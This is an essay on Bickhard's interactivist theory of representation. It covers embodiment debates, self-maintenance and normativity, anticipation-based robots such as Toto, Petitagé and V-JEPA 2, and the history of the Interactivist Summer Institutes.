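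A robot that looks for its charger when its battery is low comes closer to the real bacterium, because it switches activities in a way that keeps it running. If it fails to find the charger, it stands still until someone plugs it in. A dried bacterial spore can also revive after years with almost no metabolism, so Bickhard can't distinguish robots from organisms by pointing out that a robot survives a flat battery. A better reason to distinguish them is that the parts of an active organism are themselves open processes that need upkeep, as he notes in *Inter- and En- activism*, while a robot's motors and circuits stay as they are whether it runs or not.

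The bacterium meets both conditions, but it is a poor example of system-detectable error. Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, explains how it can be wrong on Bickhard's account. One part of the bacterium responds to sugar, and another part uses that response to select swimming, which presupposes that swimming will help. If a chemist replaces the sugar with a substance that triggers the same response but provides no energy, the bacterium swims towards it and starves. The presupposition was false, but the bacterium had no way to detect this. The coding agent detects its errors but has nothing at stake. A frog can detect its errors and has something at stake, and Bickhard's argument works best for animals like it.

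### Does the body have to be alive?

Susser starts with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that human intelligence depends on the human body. In Dreyfus's account, the body limits what a person can perceive, determines which actions are within reach, and draws her towards a better grip on her situation. Dreyfus said little about what a non-human artificial body would be, so Susser turns to Bickhard and proposes that recursive self-maintenance is "as good a definition as any" of what physically constitutes a body. He concludes that bodies are themselves intelligent, so engineers cannot add a humanoid frame to a finished computer and expect it to help. They would have to develop the body and the intelligence together, starting with simple systems that need to be intelligent to function.

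By this definition, neither a walking humanoid robot nor a human corpse has a body. This use of the word is strange, though Susser could accept it as a technical one. A more serious problem is that the definition turns "cognition requires a body" into "cognition requires recursive self-maintenance", and only Bickhard's argument about normativity supports the second claim. Beaulieu and Kriegman similarly redefine embodiment but reach a more permissive conclusion. They define it as a system's continuing negotiation of its own function, design and integrity, so a program that cannot move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot.

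Enactivists tie cognition to life more directly. Maturana and Varela called living things autopoietic, meaning they continually produce their own components. Bickhard objects that this definition leaves out the environment and the thermodynamic conditions a living thing has to maintain. He also objects that it leaves no room for learning, since a system is either autopoietic or not. Later enactivists added that living systems adapt and are precarious, because their parts would run down without the whole. Bickhard replies that calling a system precarious already implies that things can go badly for it, which is what needed explaining.

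Bickhard concedes that only systems out of equilibrium with their environments could satisfy the enactivists' definitions. The two theories therefore agree about actual organisms and differ mainly about possible machines. A machine built from factory-made parts that would fall apart without its constant activity would not be autopoietic, but it could be recursively self-maintenant. Bickhard also denies that a living process has to form a distinct unit, citing a field of crabgrass joined by runners, some alive and some decaying. This is a fair objection to enactivism, but it also raises a problem for his own theory, because success and failure have to matter to some system, and the crabgrass example leaves it unclear which system that is.

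Andy Clark's handbook chapter, *Embodiment and Explanation*, offers a reason to do without any such condition. It describes three ways in which bodies matter: they spread the work of thinking across brain, body and world, they help structure the information a system receives, and they support cognition that extends beyond the brain. A person who tilts a page to remove glare, for instance, is using her body to improve the information she receives. If bodies matter because they do jobs like these, then anything that did the same jobs could take their place, including a robot or perhaps a program. This is the functionalist position. Stapleton argues against it in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, claiming that at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally and that artificial systems would need an internal body to be cognitive in the way we are.

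Bickhard's position lies between these two. He requires a physical process that actually depends on its own upkeep, so a program that only describes such a process won't do. He doesn't require any particular material or physiology, since a flame and a bacterium have little in common chemically. A functionalist can reasonably ask why this dependence should determine whether a system represents anything, when the coding agent and the frog correct their errors in much the same way. Bickhard's answer depends entirely on the link between self-maintenance and normativity, which is the part of his theory that the examples of the forest fire and the salmon cast doubt on.

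Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use that link against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. They argue that a physical process is a computation only relative to someone's choice of which physical differences to treat as states, so computation cannot make a system's states significant to the system itself. They cite Bickhard's account of normativity to explain what is missing. They extend the criticism to the mechanistic theories of computation defended by Miłkowski, who wants to add computation to interactivism. They also apply it to "tin-can" robots, whose makers assemble the sensors, motors and controller from outside, because such robots have no metabolic stake in what happens to them, however well they behave.

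Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness, as Bickhard leaves open the possibility of robots with a stake. But their conclusion is about consciousness, while Bickhard's argument for embodiment is about representation. Someone could agree that a coding agent has no experiences and still think that it represents the file it is editing. Bishop and Nasuto note that even leading defenders of mechanistic computation deny that current language models are cognitive agents, because the models lack perception directed at the world and integrated action loops, and cannot manage goals or revise their own models. This list fits a model that only produces text better than one that runs a coding agent, since the coding agent has at least an action loop.

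Bishop and Nasuto also discuss an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues connected a culture of living rat neurons to a mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent back motor commands, forming a closed loop. Bishop and Nasuto report no evidence of independent agency or understanding, and conclude that the neurons lacked the metabolic organisation of a whole animal. The experiment is good evidence that living tissue in a closed loop is not sufficient for either. It is much weaker evidence about the role of metabolism, because the culture also lacked a brain's structure and an animal's developmental history.

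## Robots built on anticipation and the Summer Institutes

Roboticists rarely set out to explain representation, but they have to decide how a robot will choose its next action. Bickhard argued in 1996 that this engineering problem leads to his theory. He made the argument in *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, at an MIT symposium that the roboticist Maja Mataric chaired.

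### Choosing what to do next

The simplest machine does one thing all the time. A slightly more complex one follows fixed triggers, as a robot vacuum cleaner might turn right whenever its bumper touches something. Neither has to expect anything. Bickhard thinks triggers are not enough when a situation is new or has come up too rarely for a trigger to form, or when the same action sometimes works and sometimes fails. The machine then has several possible actions and no rule that picks one. It can still choose if it has indications of what each action would lead to, and it can store these indications with the pointers described earlier.

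The same arrangement lets a robot pursue goals, since it can pick the action that should lead to its goal state. Bickhard therefore treats motivation and action selection as one problem.

A robot can also choose without expecting any particular result. In the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning, a program keeps a score for each action in each situation, raises the score after a success, lowers it after a failure, and picks the action with the highest score. Bickhard could reply that the score is a forecast of how well things will go, but it doesn't predict what will happen, and most of it becomes useless when the goal changes. A robot that has learned which doors open when pushed can use that knowledge whether it is looking for its charger or for the way out. Expecting particular results therefore seems to be the better basis for a flexible robot.

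### Brooks and intelligence without representation

Rodney Brooks, also a roboticist at MIT, thought robots could do without representation. Earlier engineers had given a robot called Shakey an inner model of its surroundings and a program that used the model to plan, but they were disappointed with it even in rooms they had prepared for it. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks proposed to drop the model. He built robots out of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that read the sensors directly. In *Petitagé*, Stojanov quotes Brooks's description of such a robot: "There are no choices to be made." For the most part, the state of the world determines what the robot does.

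If Brooks's robot has no choices to make, Bickhard's argument doesn't imply that it needs representations. The two disagree about more capable robots. Brooks started at the level of insects and hoped that complex intelligence would emerge as he added layers. Bickhard considers the rejection of representation a reasonable reaction to models that had failed, but he thinks Brooks rejected too much. Bickhard also found support in Brooks's work, and cites a 1994 conference session by Brooks among the sources for his claim that some contemporary robots already have interactive representation.

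Stojanov objects that a robot with no variables cannot store past experience, so it cannot learn. He reports that researchers soon found they needed some kind of representation for navigation and other tasks harder than following a wall.

Mataric's robot Toto had a compass and a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by sound. As it explored a building, it looked for stretches where its readings stayed the same while it kept doing the same thing. Its map consisted of these stretches and the links between them, and it used the map to predict its readings on the way to a goal. A corridor on this map is a record of what Toto senses when it moves in a certain way, which is close to what Bickhard means by representation.

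### A general design for an interactive agent

In *Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics*, Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov (2006) compare Toto and several other systems with their own general design. They started from Piaget's psychology and took up interactivism later. Georgi Stojanov, then a computer scientist in Skopje, worked with Bickhard for three weeks in September 2000.

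They summarise the relation between an agent and its world in a formula:

S = f(A, E)

S is the agent's sensory input, A its actions and E the environment. A robot partly creates its own input, because what it senses depends on what it does as well as on what is there. The function f differs from agent to agent, since a robot with sonar senses the same room differently from a robot with only a bumper. The body enters the formula mainly through A, because it limits which actions are possible. For example, nobody can look forwards and backwards at once.

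The formula doesn't show that representation requires action, since it also applies to the camera above the road, for which A makes no difference. In an experiment that Stojanov and colleagues cite, Parisi and Cecconi compared neural networks that passively received their input with networks that could partly control it. The active networks were better at learning hidden properties of their environment. This is evidence that action helps, but Bickhard had set that question aside as separate from whether action is necessary.

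The general design combines innate structure, inner values, hierarchies and stages. The innate structure determines which actions a new agent can start. The environment allows some of these actions and blocks others. A monitor passes the resulting stream of actions and sensations to a pattern detector. When the detector finds a familiar pattern, it predicts the next input and influences the next action. The inner values mark some outcomes as better than others, so that the agent can steer towards the better ones. As the agent develops, it adds detectors that look for patterns among the patterns, making more complex values and behaviour possible.

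At any moment the agent has what Bickhard calls a situation image, which combines its current state with indications of how things could continue. It draws those indications from a world image, a more general network of what it could do and what would follow.

Stojanov and colleagues say the design is "far from being a blueprint". It does not specify what the values are or how the detector works.

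### Petitagé

Petitagé is a simulated agent that Stojanov and his collaborators developed in the 1990s. It lives in a two-dimensional maze with obstacles and a goal, and it can move forward, back, left or right. Stojanov gives the example that such an agent might have twelve sonars with ten levels each and a sensor that detects whether there is energy at the current spot, which together allow two trillion possible readings.

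An earlier version, from 1995, was a table that could be added to any robot's controller. Each row recorded what the robot had sensed, what it had done, and what it should sense next. The table started empty and filled as the robot moved around. Once it could predict the results of actions, it took over from the controller, because looking up an answer was faster than computing one. If a prediction failed, the table sent an "expectancy break" signal and the controller computed a new action. Stojanov took the idea from Edward Tolman, a psychologist who argued that rats learn mazes by forming expectations.

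The table could not distinguish places that look alike. A robot may get the same readings at two corners of a room, although a left turn leads to the goal from only one of them. Petitagé addresses this by storing longer stretches of experience.

The agent Petitagé starts with an inborn schema, a fixed sequence of moves that it tries to carry out wherever it is, skipping any that obstacles prevent. In a narrow corridor, the schema "forward, forward, forward, left, left, forward, forward, right" is reduced to five moves forward. Petitagé stores the moves it managed to make, along with what it sensed on the way, and links each of these stretches to the one that followed. Each link is an expectation that the second stretch will be possible after the first. Petitagé can then distinguish two corners that look the same by the routes that led to them.

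Each link also records how far Petitagé is from each of its goals. When one of its drives becomes active, Petitagé tries its inborn schema and uses the result to work out where it is. It then follows the link with the shortest distance to the relevant goal. The drive is satisfied when Petitagé senses the right thing, such as energy.

Stojanov later added a second level. In a finite maze, an agent that keeps repeating the same schema will eventually enter a cycle. Petitagé detects a cycle when the same sequence recurs more than a preset number of times. It can then make a random move, and if that takes it into a different cycle, it remembers the move as a connection between the two. Stojanov calls the cycles "proto-concepts" because they describe the maze in terms of the agent's own movements and sensations.

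He says much more about how Petitagé builds expectations than about how it revises them. His diagram includes a signal labelled "surprise", but he doesn't say what the signal changes. This omission is important from Bickhard's point of view, because he thinks systems learn by finding out that their anticipations were false.

Stojanov reports that Petitagé solved navigation problems on which classical reinforcement learning was "helpless" because it needed a different label for every place. He gives no success rates, learning times or numbers of trials. The comparison covers only learners without memory, but a reinforcement learner that remembers its recent history can also tell similar corners apart.

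### Two rooms and some numbers

Stojanov and colleagues do give figures for another experiment, in which they switched off Petitagé's navigation and let it wander through two environments, one made up of corridors and the other more open. The agent started with the same inborn schema in both, a sequence of more than thirty moves.

In the corridors, it carried out an average of 19.6 moves from the schema (standard deviation 2.18), most of them forward. In the open environment, the average was 26.9 (standard deviation 3.46), with many more turns. The same innate behaviour therefore produced different patterns of movement in the two environments, as the formula predicts.

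The agent would also need a pattern detector to tell the two environments apart. To show how one might work, Stojanov and colleagues measured the difference between pairs of move sequences as d = 1 − c/n, where c is the number of shorter sequences that the two have in common and n is a maximum used for scaling. Their original formula for n made nearly all the differences close to 1, so they used a much smaller n (350 instead of 4,340 for sequences of 27 and 20 moves) and set negative results to zero. They then plotted the sequences on a plane using multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places similar ones close together. Sequences from the same environment tended to form groups.

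This is weak evidence that Petitagé could recognise where it was. The plot's "stress", which measures how badly the distances on the plane match the original differences, was 0.38. Joseph Kruskal, who devised the measure, rated 0.2 as poor. Stojanov and colleagues drew the boundaries between the groups by hand, and they don't report how often a detector would have identified the environment correctly. More importantly for Bickhard's theory, the researchers, not Petitagé, compared the sequences, and Petitagé did nothing differently as a result. The experiment therefore shows a difference that an observer could detect and the agent might have used.

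Stojanov and Kulakov, in *Interactivist approach to representation in epigenetic agents*, describe the same experiment and add a cluster analysis, which groups sequences by similarity into a tree. The trees for the two environments had different shapes. Stojanov and Kulakov also suggest, but did not test, that inner values could affect how much an agent learns. An agent with a strong reason to master an environment would develop many finely differentiated schemas for it, while an indifferent one would develop only a few rough ones.

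### What the machines show

These systems show that engineers can build the kind of organisation Bickhard describes and that it can learn. The 1995 table makes a prediction, detects when the prediction has failed and hands over control, without an observer. Petitagé builds a usable description of a maze from its own moves. But Stojanov and colleagues conclude that nobody had fully implemented the interactivist model or was likely to do so soon. In every system they reviewed, the designers had decided how many levels of abstraction there would be and when to add one. Cherian and Troxell drew explicitly on Bickhard, but they wrote the connections between their system's behaviours by hand, so it could not learn what its actions would lead to.

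Their last example is Tam-Tam, a program of about 400 lines by Buisson. A user taps a rhythm on a key and the program tries to predict the next tap. It begins with a single regular beat. When that fails, it stretches or compresses the intervals, or creates new rhythms by adding, removing and replacing notes. It then uses the rhythm that predicts best to predict the next tap. Stojanov and colleagues think Tam-Tam illustrates many features of interactivism, including error that the system itself can detect. But on their description, the program's predictions have no effect on the user's tapping, so Tam-Tam, like the camera above the road, may not be interactive.

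None of these systems can show that anything is represented for the machine. Petitagé has no more at stake than the simulated bacterium did, so on Bickhard's later view, better navigation would not change this.

Engineers have since made learned prediction far more powerful. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms with a record of the arms' movements. They give a robot arm a picture of the desired result. The program predicts the results of various movements, and the arm starts the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. It then takes a new image and plans again. In laboratories where the model had not been trained, the arm picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

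This work comes from machine-learning research on "world models" and does not build on Bickhard, but the robot chooses actions by their expected results and compares internal states with each other, much as he recommended in 1996. However, the model learned mostly from videos it could not affect, which makes it harder to argue that useful anticipation has to come mainly from a system's own interactions.

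### The Summer Institutes

Bickhard has directed Lehigh's Institute for Interactivist Studies since 2000, and it has mainly run the Interactivist Summer Institutes. The first took place at Lehigh in July 2001. Stojanov and Trajkovski gave a tutorial there on interactivism in artificial intelligence and later developed it into part of the 2006 review.

Two months later, researchers met in Lund, Sweden, for the first international workshop on epigenetic robotics, also called developmental robotics. Engineers in this field build robots that acquire abilities through their own activity. Zlatev and Balkenius (2001) explain that the workshop was meant to bring psychologists' findings about development into the design of robots, and to use the robots to help test and clarify psychological theories. Stojanov presented Petitagé in Lund, and in his 2006 review he treats the two meetings as products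 of the same search for new ideas about embodied agents.

There were eight Institutes up to 2015. The right-hand column lists some of the subjects Bickhard spoke about or discussed on panels. Each programme also included other subjects.

| Date | Place | Some of Bickhard's subjects |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | Lehigh University | Rational agents; explaining behaviour |
| July 2003 | Copenhagen | Principles of interactivist architecture |
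| September 2005 | Clemson, South Carolina | Jerry Fodor; the brain |
| May 2007 | American University of Paris | Emergence; the brain |
| June 2009 | Vancouver | Ethics; early social development |
| July–August 2011 | Syros, Greece | The brain; ethics |
| August 2013 | University of South Florida | Anticipation in the brain |
| June 2015 | Bilkent University, Ankara | Enactivism; ethics |

Lehigh University's *Institute for Interactivist Studies* (2025) places the 2013 meeting in Tampa, but Bickhard's vita gives a university address in nearby St. Petersburg. According to Lehigh, the Institutes have attracted philosophers, psychologists, biologists, roboticists and linguists from more than twenty countries. The organisers did not present the Institutes as neutral, and the announcement for the Interactivist Summer Institute (2015) calls the encodingist approach "a fruitless maze of blind alleys".

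Several publications grew out of the meetings. Bickhard's comparison of interactivism with enactivism began as a talk in Ankara. He and the philosopher Richard Campbell gave a talk on emergence in Paris, and in 2011 they published an article with the same title in a special issue of *Axiomathes* on interactivism. An earlier special issue, which *Synthese* published in 2009, includes work by Campbell and by Cliff Hooker, who had spoken with Bickhard at the first Institute. Bickhard says in his introduction that the issue concentrates on metaphysics and on how biological function and representation emerge. He remained interested in robotics, and in 2011 he and Ziemke introduced a special issue on cognitive robotics in *New Ideas in Psychology*, which Bickhard edits.

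The next meeting was an online conference in honour of Bickhard from 25 to 27 June 2021. PhilEvents' *Interactivism in Perspective* (2021) lists panels on normativity, representation and language, with Bickhard on all three. The representation panel also included some of his critics: Millikan, whose theory he attacks in the handbook chapter; Miłkowski, who wants to bring back a kind of correspondence; and Dan Hutto, an enactivist who denies that the simplest minds have representational content. Stojanov gave a talk, but there was no panel on robotics. Lehigh's catalogue for 2025–26 lists no Institute after this conference.
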